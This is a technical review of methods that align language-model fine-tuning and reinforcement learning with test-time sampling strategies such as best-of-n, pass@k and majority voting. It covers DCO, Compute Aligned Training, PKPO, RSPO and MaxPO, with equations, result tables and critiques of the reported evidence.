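The gains also depend heavily on the training $n$. With $n=16$, pass@32 on MATH was 60% for BoN-RLB and BoN-RLB(P) and 58% for BoN-RL-S, so none of them clearly beat the untrained model's 60.0%. All three beat the 55% from STaR, which trains a model on its own correct answers. Raising $n$ to 32 improved BoN-RL-S by 9 points, and the two binary methods fell behind it. Chow and colleagues attribute the binary methods' weaker results to instability from the growing gap between the success and failure weights. BoN-RLB(P),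 the positive-only method, has no failure weight, so this can't fully explain its results.

For supervised training, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 32 solutions to each MATH problem and kept the correct ones. Ordinary SFT on these solutions made Gemma 2B significantly worse. BoN-SFT did better as $n$ increased, and both best-of-n accuracy and pass@n were highest at $n=32$, but the researchers turned to RL to get substantial gains over the original model.

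The methods ranked the same way on the 9B model, trained with $n=8$. BoN-RL-V was best with the learned verifier, BoN-RL-S was best on pass@n, and both did substantially better than the untrained model. Models of both sizes also improved on two benchmarks not used in training, Functional MATH and MathOdyssey. MathOdyssey is the stronger test, because Functional MATH consists of variants of MATH problems, and nearly all of MATH was in the training set.

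Chow and colleagues conclude that their models learn to mix their best answers with more varied ones. They infer this from accuracy and pass@n, without measuring how varied the answers are.

### Training with the verifier used at test time

Chow and colleagues say it is critical to train with the same verifier that will later select answers. BoN-RL-V, which trains with the learned verifier, had the highest best-of-32 accuracy when that verifier selected the answers. BoN-RL-S and BoN-RLB, which select with the true reward during training, also improved this accuracy, but by much less. BoN-RL-V did not significantly improve pass@32, which is equivalent to selecting with the true reward.

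These results fit the example with convincing errors. An exact selector never picks a convincing error when a correct answer is available, so training with one does little to reduce these errors. Training with the learned verifier does reduce them, but this may take away from learning to solve new problems.

The comparison with ordinary RL is less informative. RL-V, the baseline for best-of-n accuracy, was trained to maximize the verifier's score and performed poorly, probably because it exploited the verifier's mistakes. BoN-RL-V had access to the true reward, so selection is not the only difference between the two methods.

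Four distillation baselines have a similar problem, since none of them uses the true reward to select training answers. The researchers sampled 16 answers per problem from the original model and fine-tuned it on the answer the verifier scored highest, on all 16, on a sample weighted by verifier score, or on the majority answer. All four baselines improved best-of-n accuracy, but by less than BoN-RL-V.

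### Temperature and the number of samples

Raising the *temperature*, a sampling setting, takes less compute and makes answers more varied by making unlikely tokens more probable. Chow and colleagues measured how temperature interacts with $n$ before any special training.

With an exact verifier, more samples always helped, and the best temperature rose with $n$. Pass@n at temperature $T$ closely followed $\exp(a\,n^{b})$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on $T$. These fits explained 99.8% of the variance for the 2B model and 98.6% for the 9B model.

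With the learned verifier, low temperatures generally worked better. At high temperatures, accuracy eventually fell as $n$ grew, because larger sets of samples were more likely to include a wrong answer that the verifier scored highly. Accuracy kept improving with $n$ only at very low temperatures. The 9B policy and verifier had the same problem to a lesser extent.

The best settings also varied by problem. Easy problems did well at low temperature with any number of samples, while hard ones needed a higher temperature and more samples. A developer can't directly use these per-problem settings, because finding them requires knowing the correct answers.

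Adjusting the temperature did not remove the benefit of training. Models trained at a temperature of 1.0 beat the untrained model at 0.1, 1.0 and 1.5. For BoN-RL-S, the gain in pass@n was larger at higher temperatures, so training and temperature seem to add different kinds of variety.

### The missing KL penalty

As mentioned earlier, Balashankar and colleagues object that this objective has a degenerate optimum because it has no KL penalty.

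The implementation does include a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to an *anchor*, a moving average of the policy's recent weights. The penalty's coefficient falls from 1.0 to 0.075 during training. The published update rate is 0.01. If this means the anchor moves 1% of the way towards the current policy at each step, the original model's share of the anchor drops below 1% after about 460 of the 2,500 steps.

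This penalty limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move. If the policy collapses to one answer, the penalty is zero once the anchor matches it, so the objection still applies to the optimum. It applies less to the trained models, because training may have stopped well before the optimum.

Adding a fixed penalty to the binary objective requires only an extra KL term on the policy in the formulas above. In an appendix, Chow and colleagues consider a version that instead penalizes the distribution of the selected answer, but they warn that even a perfect solution to the resulting training loss might not be optimal.

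They tested their models only on mathematics and code and did not report the KL divergence from the original model. The experiments therefore don't show whether the trained models kept their other abilities, which is the practical concern behind the objection.

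## How can supervised fine-tuning be matched to later sampling?

Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model as if the system would sample only one answer. Its standard loss, *cross-entropy*, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the training answer. BoN-SFT, from the previous section, adapts this loss to a verifier that picks one answer. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) studies the simpler case of an exact verifier, where the goal is pass@n.

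### Longer training can lower coverage

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-base on 12,000 MATH problems and tested it on the other 500. The model had to give each final answer without any working.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 epochs | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 epochs | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
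| 4 epochs | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Each extra epoch of fine-tuning made a single answer more likely to be right, but reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 256 or more tries. The same happened with a 70-billion-parameter version, whose pass@256 fell from 68.8% to 44.2% over four epochs while its pass@1 rose from 5.9% to 7.9%.

The 8B model's pass@4k also fell on AIME 2024, a harder competition, from 80.5% to 35.8%. Pass@4k on AIME mostly measures how varied the guesses are, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and uniform random guessing would hit the right answer to about 98% of problems within 4,000 tries. Many MATH answers are short numbers too, so some of the coverage lost on MATH probably came from lucky guesses.

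### Where the overconfidence comes from

Chen and colleagues blame overconfidence. As training went on, the model assigned more probability to its greedy answer, the one it produces by always choosing the most likely token. By the end, only a small portion of its highly confident answers were correct. Drawing more samples from such a model mostly repeats the same mistakes.

Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the problems in some group, where one answer is right 60% of the time and another is right 40% of the time. With one sample, it should always give the first answer. With $n$ samples, the best probability $q$ for the first answer satisfies

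$$\frac{q}{1-q} = 1.5^{1/(n-1)},$$

which gives 60% for two samples, 53% for four and 51% for 16. At 16 samples, a model that always gives the first answer still solves 60% of the problems, while a nearly even split solves practically all of them. Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the best policy's highest confidence, both of which fall as $n$ grows.

Minimizing cross-entropy isn't equivalent to maximizing pass@1 in general, although they describe it that way. In the example, cross-entropy is lowest at $q = 60\%$, which matches the true frequencies and works almost perfectly with 16 samples. Extreme confidence is more likely to come from fitting a finite training set, where each problem has one answer and every epoch repeats it.

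Stopping fine-tuning earlier should recover some coverage. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, 2026) proposes an early-stopping algorithm that chooses the checkpoint and the amount of test-time computation together. It reports cutting training computation by up to 92% without losing accuracy.

Repetition can't be the only cause, because the conflict appeared during the first epoch. Chen and colleagues calculated how a small cross-entropy step on unseen problems of each difficulty would change a test loss based on pass@256. When the model was 11% of the way through the epoch, a step on problems of any difficulty would have lowered the loss. At 86%, a step on the second-easiest problems would no longer have lowered it, and a step on the easiest would have raised it. The model was already more confident on easy problems, and the extra confidence from training on them carried over to problems where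 it was often wrong.

### Direct Coverage Optimization

Their remedy, Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO), replaces the probability of giving the training answer once with the probability of giving it at least once in $n$ samples:

$$\ell_{\text{DCO}} = -\log\bigl(1-(1-p)^n\bigr).$$

Differentiating with respect to $p$ gives $-n(1-p)^{n-1}/(1-(1-p)^n)$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient times a weight:

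$$\nabla\ell_{\text{DCO}} = w\,\nabla(-\log p), \qquad w = \frac{n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}}{1-(1-p)^n}.$$

For $n=16$ and $p=0.01$, the numerator is $0.16 \times 0.860 = 0.138$ and the denominator is 0.149, so the weight is 0.93. At $p=0.5$, the model almost never misses the answer in 16 tries. The weight is 0.00024, so training on that example practically stops.

| Probability of the training answer | DCO weight, n = 16 | DCO weight, n = 256 | RL weight for pass@16 |
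|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | practically 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | practically 0 | 0.00049 |

The last column gives $n(1-p)^{n-1}$, the factor that multiplies the ordinary reinforcement learning gradient to give the pass@n gradient. It can reach $n$, while the DCO weight never exceeds 1. Cross-entropy doesn't need a factor above 1 because its logarithm already puts more weight on unlikely answers.

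The weight declines more gradually than Chen and colleagues say. They describe it as negligible once $p$ exceeds $1/n$, but for large $n$ it is 0.58 at $p = 1/n$, 0.16 at $p = 3/n$ and 0.03 at $p = 5/n$.

Examples with tiny weights waste space in a training batch, so the researchers replaced any example whose weight was below 0.3. With $n=256$, this excludes every answer that the model already gives more than about 0.8% of the time, so DCO also selects hard examples.

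On MATH, training with $n=256$ left the model much less confident after four epochs than training with cross-entropy did. No single training value of $n$ was best for every number of test samples. The best value was usually close to the number of samples used at test time. The 70B model gave similar results.

### Reasoning traces and proofs

When a model reasons before answering, $p$ is harder to calculate because many reasoning traces can lead to the same answer. Chen and colleagues estimated it by sampling 64 traces per problem, and skipped problems that the model solved more than about 10% of the time. They estimate that generating these traces for one batch takes about ten times as much computation as the training step. Skipping problems adds to the computation, since the system has to sample traces for more problems to fill a batch.

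| MATH with reasoning traces | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 3 epochs | 9.0% ± 0.1 | 41.6% ± 0.4 | 61.7% ± 0.4 |
| Cross-entropy, 5 epochs | 9.9% ± 0.1 | 40.9% ± 0.4 | 60.9% ± 0.6 |
| DCO for n = 64, 3 epochs | 8.3% ± 0.1 | 42.6% ± 0.6 | 63.1% ± 0.8 |
| DCO for n = 64, 5 epochs | 7.8% ± 0.1 | 42.8% ± 0.5 | 64.3% ± 0.6 |

Overtraining did much less damage here. Between the third and fifth epochs, cross-entropy's pass@64 fell by about the size of the standard errors. DCO scored 2.6 points higher at pass@64 than the best cross-entropy checkpoint, a difference more than three times its standard error. Early stopping alone would not have produced this gain, although DCO also used far more computation.

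Theorem proving adds another complication, because every step of a proof must be valid. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model to write proofs for the Lean proof checker. Applying DCO to whole proofs raised the success rate on the MiniF2F benchmark from 37.4% to 38.7% with about 4,000 attempts.

They then applied the DCO weight at each step, replacing $n$ with a smaller number, $N_{\text{eff}}$. This keeps the model from becoming much more than $1/N_{\text{eff}}$ confident in any one step, so it explores roughly $N_{\text{eff}}$ options per step. With four options per step, a particular four-step proof has a probability of about 1 in 256, so 4,000 attempts would very likely include it. With 32 options, the probability is about 1 in a million. The best search width therefore shrinks as proofs get longer.

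On 2,000 test theorems from Lean's mathematical library, the best setting proved 56.5%, compared with 55.6% for cross-entropy. That gain is smaller than the standard error of about 1.1 points on each figure. Combining the attempts of five models with different $N_{\text{eff}}$ values raised the rate to 62.2%, while the cross-entropy model reached 57.0% with the same total number of attempts. This gain is much larger than the standard error, but a comparison with five separately trained cross-entropy models would show how much of it comes from combining models rather than from varying $N_{\text{eff}}$.

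### Compute Aligned Training

DCO covers only pass@n. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, April 2026) extends the idea to other ways of using samples. Like Balashankar and colleagues, Ousherovitch and Tewari treat a test-time strategy as an operator that turns the policy's distribution into the distribution of final answers. The supervised loss is $-\log\tilde p$, where $\tilde p$ is the probability that the whole system returns the correct answer.

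The exact gradient depends on every answer the model might give, because making a wrong answer more likely can also change the outcome. Ousherovitch and Tewari keep only the effect of the correct answer's own probability, which they call the diagonal approximation:

$$\nabla(-\log\tilde p) \approx w\,\nabla(-\log p), \qquad w = \frac{p}{\tilde p}\,\frac{\partial\tilde p}{\partial p}.$$

The weight measures how much a small relative increase in $p$ improves the final result. For reinforcement learning, it is $\partial\tilde p/\partial p$. Calculating either weight adds almost no computation to training.

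For pass@n the approximation is exact, because the check ignores how the wrong answers are distributed. Substituting $\tilde p = 1-(1-p)^n$ gives DCO.

It is not exact for majority voting. An answer with probability 0.35 will usually win if its strongest rival has 0.1, but not if the rival has 0.5. The method simplifies this contest by requiring at least $v$ correct votes out of $n$, which gives the weight

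$$w = \frac{v\binom{n}{v}p^v(1-p)^{n-v}}{\sum_{i=v}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}}.$$

With 16 votes and a threshold of four, the weight is 3.9 at $p=0.01$, 1.5 at 0.25 and 0.11 at 0.5. Training therefore puts strong emphasis on answers that are unlikely to get four votes and little on those that almost certainly will.

For best-of-n, a response's weight is $nP_<^{\,n-1}$, where $P_<$ is the share of the policy's responses that score lower. This weight is also approximate, because making lower-scoring responses more likely increases a good response's chance of being selected.

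With $n=8$, Ousherovitch and Tewari found that the approximation overestimated the gradient by an average of 24% for majority voting on 81 MATH problems, and by 26% for best-of-n on protein sequences. They suggest a lower learning rate for best-of-n. Both estimates assume that raising the probability of a correct answer lowers the probabilities of other answers in proportion to their current values. Under that assumption, the approximate and exact gradients point in the same direction, so these checks can detect errors only in the gradient's size.

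Another problem with the best-of-n experiments is that they multiply the weight by the response's normalized *advantage* (roughly, its reward minus the average) instead of its reward. Subtracting the average doesn't change the expected gradient in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it does here because the weight differs between responses. In the earlier example with evenly spread rewards and $n=4$, a move from quantile 0.8 to 0.95 was worth 6.6 times as much as one from 0.2 to 0.5. Using the advantage raises that ratio to about 97, so training favors the very best responses much more than best-of-four requires.

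### Results on mathematics

Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct on MATH. The table compares standard training with the matched objective, with standard errors in parentheses. The standard errors in the last column assume that the two test results are independent, but both models answered the same problems, so the true error of the difference may be smaller.

| Matched objective | Measure | Standard | Matched | Difference | Standard error of difference |
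|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, pass@64 | pass@64 | 59.8% (2.2) | 67.6% (2.1) | +7.8 | 3.0 |
| Supervised, pass@64 | pass@1 | 15.8% (1.6) | 13.5% (1.5) | −2.3 | 2.2 |
| Supervised, majority of 16 | Majority of 64 | 23.9% (1.9) | 26.2% (2.0) | +2.3 | 2.8 |
| RL, pass@16 | pass@32 | 35.8% (2.1) | 40.0% (2.2) | +4.2 | 3.1 |
| RL, majority of 4 | Majority of 16 | 19.2% (1.8) | 23.0% (1.9) | +3.8 | 2.6 |

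Only the gain in pass@64 is more than twice its standard error. The loss in pass@1 is about the size of its standard error, and the gain in majority voting from supervised fine-tuning is smaller than its standard error. The model trained for majority voting over 64 samples gained just 1 point with 64 votes. The standard errors account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs.

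The pass@64 result also connects most clearly to the theory. In that experiment the model learned to give answers without reasoning steps, so its probability for the correct answer is easy to calculate. For supervised majority voting, and for pass@n in reinforcement learning, the implementation instead uses the probability of one entire reasoning trace. A 100-token trace has a probability above 0.1% only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is above 93%. Almost every trace has a probability below 0.1%, even for problems that the model usually solves.

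The weight is then close to its maximum for nearly every example, and AdamW, the optimizer used here, largely cancels a constant factor. If the experiments followed this description, training with those objectives was close to ordinary training, and the improvements may be mostly due to chance. Sampling several traces to estimate the success rate, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids this problem but takes more compute.

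Ousherovitch and Tewari also propose a low-compute way to choose $n$ for training, based on how closely the weights for two values of $n$ match across all values of $p$. It predicts that models trained for 4, 16 and 64 samples will overtake standard training at 2, 8 and 32 test samples, respectively. The measured curves cross at roughly these points, but the gaps near the crossings are much smaller than the standard errors.

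Matched supervised training may also help later reinforcement learning, which gets no useful signal from a problem if every sample is wrong. In a test on 100 problems, Ousherovitch and Tewari trained one model with cross-entropy and another for pass@16, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both. The model trained for pass@16 did better at every number of samples. Its pass@1 was about 5.6%, compared with 4.1% for the other model, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance with so few problems.

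### Results on protein generation

Ousherovitch and Tewari tested best-of-n training on ProtGPT2, a language model that writes protein sequences. In both tasks, they used a formula to calculate the reward from the sequence's hydrophobicity, the share of its amino acids that repel water. They did not test the proteins in a laboratory.

In the first task, the reward had a low peak at a hydrophobicity of 0.35, a penalty between 0.45 and 0.60, and a peak three times as high at 0.75. In the second, the model received one sequence and had to generate another with the opposite hydrophobicity, so an input of 0.8 required an output of 0.2. The table gives the expected best reward, with standard errors in parentheses.

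| Task and training | 1 sample | 4 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task, standard RL | 3.18 (0.15) | 5.30 (0.14) | 10.06 (0.08) |
| First task, trained for best-of-four | 9.73 (0.09) | 11.92 (0.03) | 12.16 (0.01) |
| Second task, standard RL | 7.26 (0.24) | 8.02 (0.21) | 8.89 (0.16) |
| Second task, trained for best-of-four | 5.82 (0.27) | 9.05 (0.16) | 9.94 (0.06) |

All of these differences are far larger than their standard errors. In the first task, best-of-four training tripled the reward from a single sample. The standard model stayed near the low peak because moving towards the high one meant producing penalized sequences. Best-of-n training puts little weight on such failures, so the model could cross the gap. The advantage shrinks with more samples, since even the standard model occasionally finds the high peak.

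On the second task, as expected, best-of-four training lowered the reward from a single sample by 1.4 but raised the reward from the best of four by 1.0. The model produced more varied sequences, so one of them was more likely to suit the input.

### Gradient variance

Ousherovitch and Tewari list gradient variance as the method's first limitation. Large weights make training depend on a few examples, and the variance grows with the square of the weight. Supervised pass@n training avoids this because its weight never exceeds 1. For majority voting, the weight on hard examples approaches the vote threshold $v$. The model trained for 64 votes used a threshold of 26, which can multiply the variance by up to 676. Performance was also sensitive to the threshold, and at 16 the model did worse than standard training.

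In reinforcement learning, the pass@n weight approaches $n$ on hard problems, so the variance can grow by a factor of $n^2$, or 256 for 16 samples. For best-of-n, the average squared weight is $n^2/(2n-1)$, which is only about 8 for 16 samples.

To limit the variance in pass@n training, the researchers replaced the exact reinforcement-learning weight with the supervised weight, which is $n$ times too small on the hardest problems. When trained for $n=16$, the model reached 40.0% at pass@32 with the supervised weight and 37.2% with the exact weight. For majority voting, the exact weight did better, with 23.0% against 21.7% at 16 votes when trained for four. Neither difference exceeds the standard errors, so these experiments don't show which weight is better.

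The framework also needs a formula for the final answer's probability. Ousherovitch and Tewari warn that this formula may not be simple for multi-step methods such as tree search and may be impossible to derive for some software agents.

### Changing the training data instead of the loss

Other researchers have tried to preserve variety without choosing a value of $n$. *SED-SFT* (2026) adds a term to the cross-entropy loss to encourage variety, but only where several continuations are reasonable. *TailSFT* (2026) filters the supervised training signal to improve coverage and the results of later reinforcement learning.

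*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) keeps the ordinary loss and changes the data. Its method, DRY-SFT, asks a model to solve each problem five times in a row, showing it the earlier attempts and requesting a different solution each time. It then trains the model to produce each of the five solutions from the problem alone. The model learns to vary its answers across independent samples, so it no longer needs to see its earlier attempts. The method doesn't check whether the solutions are correct.

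This method raised pass@100 on three programming benchmarks by 10.8 to 12.5 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Training instead on five independently sampled solutions changed pass@100 by −3.4 to +1.8 points, so the gain comes from showing the model its earlier attempts. The gains also held when Fithian and colleagues trained on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half. Pass@1 fell by about 2 points on two of the benchmarks and by 6.4 on the third, a set of data-science problems.

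## How are pass@k and max@k trained with reinforcement learning?

Supervised methods need example answers, while reinforcement learning only needs a way to score the model's own. As earlier sections showed, the gradient of pass@k on one problem is the ordinary gradient times $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. A training system doesn't know $p$, however. It has $m$ sampled answers to each problem and their rewards, and it has to turn these into an update of the form

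$$\sum_{i=1}^m A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x).$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the advantage $A_i$ is an answer's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of the other answers. Training makes the answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. For pass@k, an answer's value also depends on the other answers, because a second correct answer among the k doesn't raise the score.

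A method is *unbiased* if its updates average to the exact gradient over many batches. Unbiased methods can still differ in variance, which is how much their updates fluctuate from batch to batch.

### Sharing one outcome among k answers

When the scorer is exact, the unbiased formula given earlier for best-of-n gives all $k$ answers in a group the best reward among them. A wrong answer then gets credit whenever another answer in its group is right. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "hitchhiking". The undeserved credit averages out over many batches, because the other answers don't depend on the wrong one, but it makes each update noisy.

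Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the noise with a *leave-one-out* baseline. They subtract the outcome that the group would have had without the answer:

$$A_i = \max(r_1,\dots,r_k) - \max_{j\ne i} r_j.$$

Only the best answer gets a nonzero advantage, equal to its lead over the second best. If answers are simply right or wrong, a group produces an update only when exactly one answer is right. For $k=8$, this happens 39% of the time at a success rate of 12.5%, 7% of the time at 1%, and 3% at 50%. The same baseline works for majority voting, where an answer affects the result only if the leading answer is one vote ahead.

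A second version also subtracts the group's average advantage. With $k=8$, if only one answer is correct, its advantage is 7/8 and each wrong answer's is −1/8. Tang and colleagues describe this version as biased, but the bias is mild because the average update is exactly the gradient for $k-1$ samples. Training with groups of eight therefore optimizes pass@7.

They trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on about 13,000 programming problems from CodeContests. The table gives results on the CodeContests test set and on the hard part of TACO, another collection of competition problems.

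| Training | CodeContests, pass@10 | CodeContests, pass@100 | TACO hard, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, ordinary | 35.1% | 39.8% | 11.8% |
| Policy gradient, pass@8 | 41.7% | 51.8% | 18.0% |
| PPO, ordinary | 34.6% | 41.1% | 11.1% |
| PPO, pass@8 with average subtracted | 45.1% | 56.3% | 21.3% |

The gains are larger at 100 samples than at 10, even though training used $k=8$. However, pass@1 on CodeContests is 2 to 6 points lower. Part of the gains may come from training the ordinary models for too long. Their pass@8 fell during training, so an earlier checkpoint might have been a stronger baseline. With PPO, the ordinary model also moved much further from its reference policy.

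The evidence from mathematics is weaker. With Llama 3 8B on MATH, pass@4 training did slightly better than ordinary training on the training problems and about the same on the test problems. The 70B model showed no clear benefit. Its pass@4 on the training problems was already about 90%, so few groups contained exactly one correct answer. On HARP, a harder set of mathematics problems, the 70B model's pass@4 on the training problems improved significantly.

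### Using every group in the batch

A system that samples $m > k$ answers to a problem can form many groups of $k$ from them. If $c$ of the $m$ answers are right, the share of all such groups that contain at least one right answer is $1-\binom{m-c}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$, which is the unbiased estimate of pass@k used in evaluation.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (PKPO), estimate the gradient in the same way. They apply the shared-outcome rule to every group of size $k$ and average the results. An answer's reward is then the share of all groups that both contain it and succeed. Each answer belongs to a share $k/m$ of the groups. Every group with a right answer succeeds, while a wrong answer's group fails only if its other $k-1$ members are also wrong. The rewards are therefore

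$$r_{\text{right}} = \frac{k}{m}, \qquad r_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{k}{m}\left(1-\binom{m-1-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{m-1}{k-1}\right).$$

If $m=4$, $k=2$, and only one answer is right, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1/2 and the right answer's reward is 3/6. Each wrong answer also belongs to three pairs, but only one of those pairs includes the right answer, so the wrong answer's reward is 1/6.

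These rewards still credit an answer for the success of others in its group. If three of the four answers are right, all six pairs succeed, so the wrong answer earns as much as each right one. Walder and Karkhanis therefore extend Tang and colleagues' baseline to every group, subtracting what the group would have scored without the answer. In the example, a wrong answer now gets zero, and a right answer gets 1/6 for each wrong answer it is paired with.

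Zhang and colleagues reach the same result by another route. They calculate the probability that a given answer is the best of $k$, and differentiate the resulting objective. For right-or-wrong rewards, their unbiased estimator gives a right answer the advantage

$$\frac{k}{m}\binom{m-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{m-1}{k-1},$$

which is exactly what PKPO gives after subtracting its baseline. The two methods also agree for graded rewards without ties.

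### Advantages that average to zero

With this baseline, no advantage is ever negative. Takashiro and colleagues point out that the advantages therefore don't average to zero, although the updates still average to the exact gradient. Adding the same positive number to every advantage doesn't change the average update, but it adds noise to each batch by raising the probability of whatever the model sampled.

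Subtracting the average advantage of the other answers would introduce bias, because those advantages depend on the answer in question as a rival. Takashiro and colleagues instead use a *leave-two-out* baseline. They recalculate each other answer's advantage as if the answer in question had never existed, and subtract the average of these. They call the method MaxPO and show that its advantage has a simple form:

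$$A_i = \frac{k}{m}\,(u_i - v_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the average outcome of the groups of size $k$ that contain the answer, and $v_i$ is the average outcome of those that do not. These advantages sum to zero in every batch.

MaxPO's advantages also equal PKPO's rewards before the baseline, minus their average over the batch, with the result multiplied by $m/(m-k)$. The second version from Tang and colleagues is the special case where $k$ is one less than the number of samples.

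The table gives the advantages for $m=4$ and $k=2$. In each cell, the first number is for a right answer and the second for a wrong one. In the ordinary column, the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other three.

| Right answers out of four | Ordinary | Pass@2, shared outcome | PKPO and RSPO | MaxPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1/4, −1/12 | +1/2, +1/6 | +1/2, 0 | +1/2, −1/6 |
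| 2 | +1/6, −1/6 | +1/2, +1/3 | +1/3, 0 | +1/6, −1/6 |
| 3 | +1/12, −1/4 | +1/2, +1/2 | +1/6, 0 | 0, 0 |

The three pass@2 columns have the same average update, $2(1-p)\nabla p$. In PKPO, for example, a batch with $c$ right answers gives them a total weight of $c(4-c)/6$, which averages to $2p(1-p)$ over all batches. Multiplying this by the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over right answers, which is $\nabla p/p$, gives the exact gradient. When three of the four answers are right, every pair contains at least one right answer, so MaxPO doesn't update the policy, while ordinary training still favors the right answers.

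### Graded rewards

For max@k, the outcome of a group is its best reward, and everything else stays the same. If we sort the rewards so that $g_1\le\dots\le g_m$, the unbiased estimate of max@k is

$$\sum_{i=k}^m \binom{i-1}{k-1} g_i \Big/ \binom{m}{k},$$

because $g_i$ is the best reward in $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ groups.

Suppose four programs pass 20%, 40%, 50% and 90% of their tests. With $k=2$, their rewards have weights 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the estimate of max@2 is 0.68. Under PKPO, the program that passes 50% scores 0.3 higher than the first program and 0.1 higher than the second. Dividing the sum of these differences by six, the number of possible pairs, gives the program an advantage of 0.07.

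| Tests passed | 20% | 40% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advantage | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0 | +0.13 |
| PKPO, k = 2 | 0 | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.27 |
| MaxPO, k = 2 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.05 | +0.22 |

Sorting the rewards takes most of the time, so PKPO adds very little to the cost of training.

### Results for PKPO, RSPO and MaxPO

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with 16 samples per problem. They tested the models on MATH, HumanEval, and an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few colored grids. The table gives pass@16, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives results for the method from Tang and colleagues, which requires $k$ to equal the number of samples.

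| Model and test | Ordinary | PKPO, k = 8 | Tang and colleagues, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 42.6% | 48.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 56.8% | 61.9% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, HumanEval | 61.0% | 71.9% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 72.8% | 79.3% | 75.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 8.2% | 44.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 8.0% | 43.1% | 18.0% |

Training with $k=8$ gave better results at 16 samples than training with $k=16$. The 16 answers in a batch form 12,870 groups of eight but only one group of 16, so the updates are noisiest at $k=16$.

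The ARC-AGI-1 gains are by far the largest, and they extend to single answers. Gemma's pass@1 was 2% with ordinary training and 27% with PKPO. During training, the ordinary run solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once, and the PKPO run solved 84%. The objective may not explain the whole difference. When every problem is hard, the factor $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ is close to $k$ for all of them, which is much like raising the learning rate. Also, only the ordinary runs penalized wrong answers.

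Walder and Karkhanis's method also allows $k$ to change during training. Using $k=8$ for the first 1,500 steps and $k=1$ afterwards gave better pass@k than ordinary training for every $k$ above 1, with no loss in pass@1.

Zhang and colleagues tested RSPO on Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On five mathematics benchmarks, the best $k$ for training was usually the $k$ used in the test. They compared RSPO with the shared-outcome rule without a baseline, which did worse as $k$ grew from 2 to 8. This supports their account of hitchhiking, but leave-one-out would have been a stronger method to compare against. With $k=4$, performance improved as the number of samples per problem rose from 4 to 32, and they recommend using at least $2k$ samples.

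Zhang and colleagues consider RSPO's lack of negative advantages a strength, because negative advantages can push an answer's log-probability down without limit and make training unstable. Takashiro and colleagues consider this lack a flaw. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for max@2, estimated gradient variance from the optimizer's running averages, and found it 77.4% lower with MaxPO than with PKPO at the end of training. Across five mathematics benchmarks, MaxPO improved average pass@256 over PKPO by 2.4% on that model and by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO remained competitive when the test allowed only a few samples.

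### Dividing by the standard deviation

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, applied GRPO's division by the standard deviation to the outcomes of groups of samples. They first split the samples into separate groups and gave every answer its group's advantage. They then tried drawing overlapping groups at random from the same samples, which worked about as well on pass@k with 32 samples per problem as separate groups did with 128.

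Their final version averages over all possible groups with a formula. If $\hat P$ is the batch's estimate of pass@k, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat P}{\hat P}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{c}{m-c}\,A_{\text{right}}.$$

For $m=4$ and $k=2$, right and wrong answers get advantages of 1 and −1/3 when one answer is right, and 0.45 and −0.45 when two are. Within each batch, these are proportional to MaxPO's advantages, as Takashiro and colleagues show in general. But dividing by the standard deviation, which differs from batch to batch, changes how much weight each problem gets relative to the others. In this example, the batch with two right answers gains about a third in weight relative to the batch with one.

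Chen, Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for pass@k on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles. Pass@k improved throughout training without lowering pass@1, whereas ordinary training stalled. When they then switched to ordinary training, the model scored higher on the puzzles than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are much larger.

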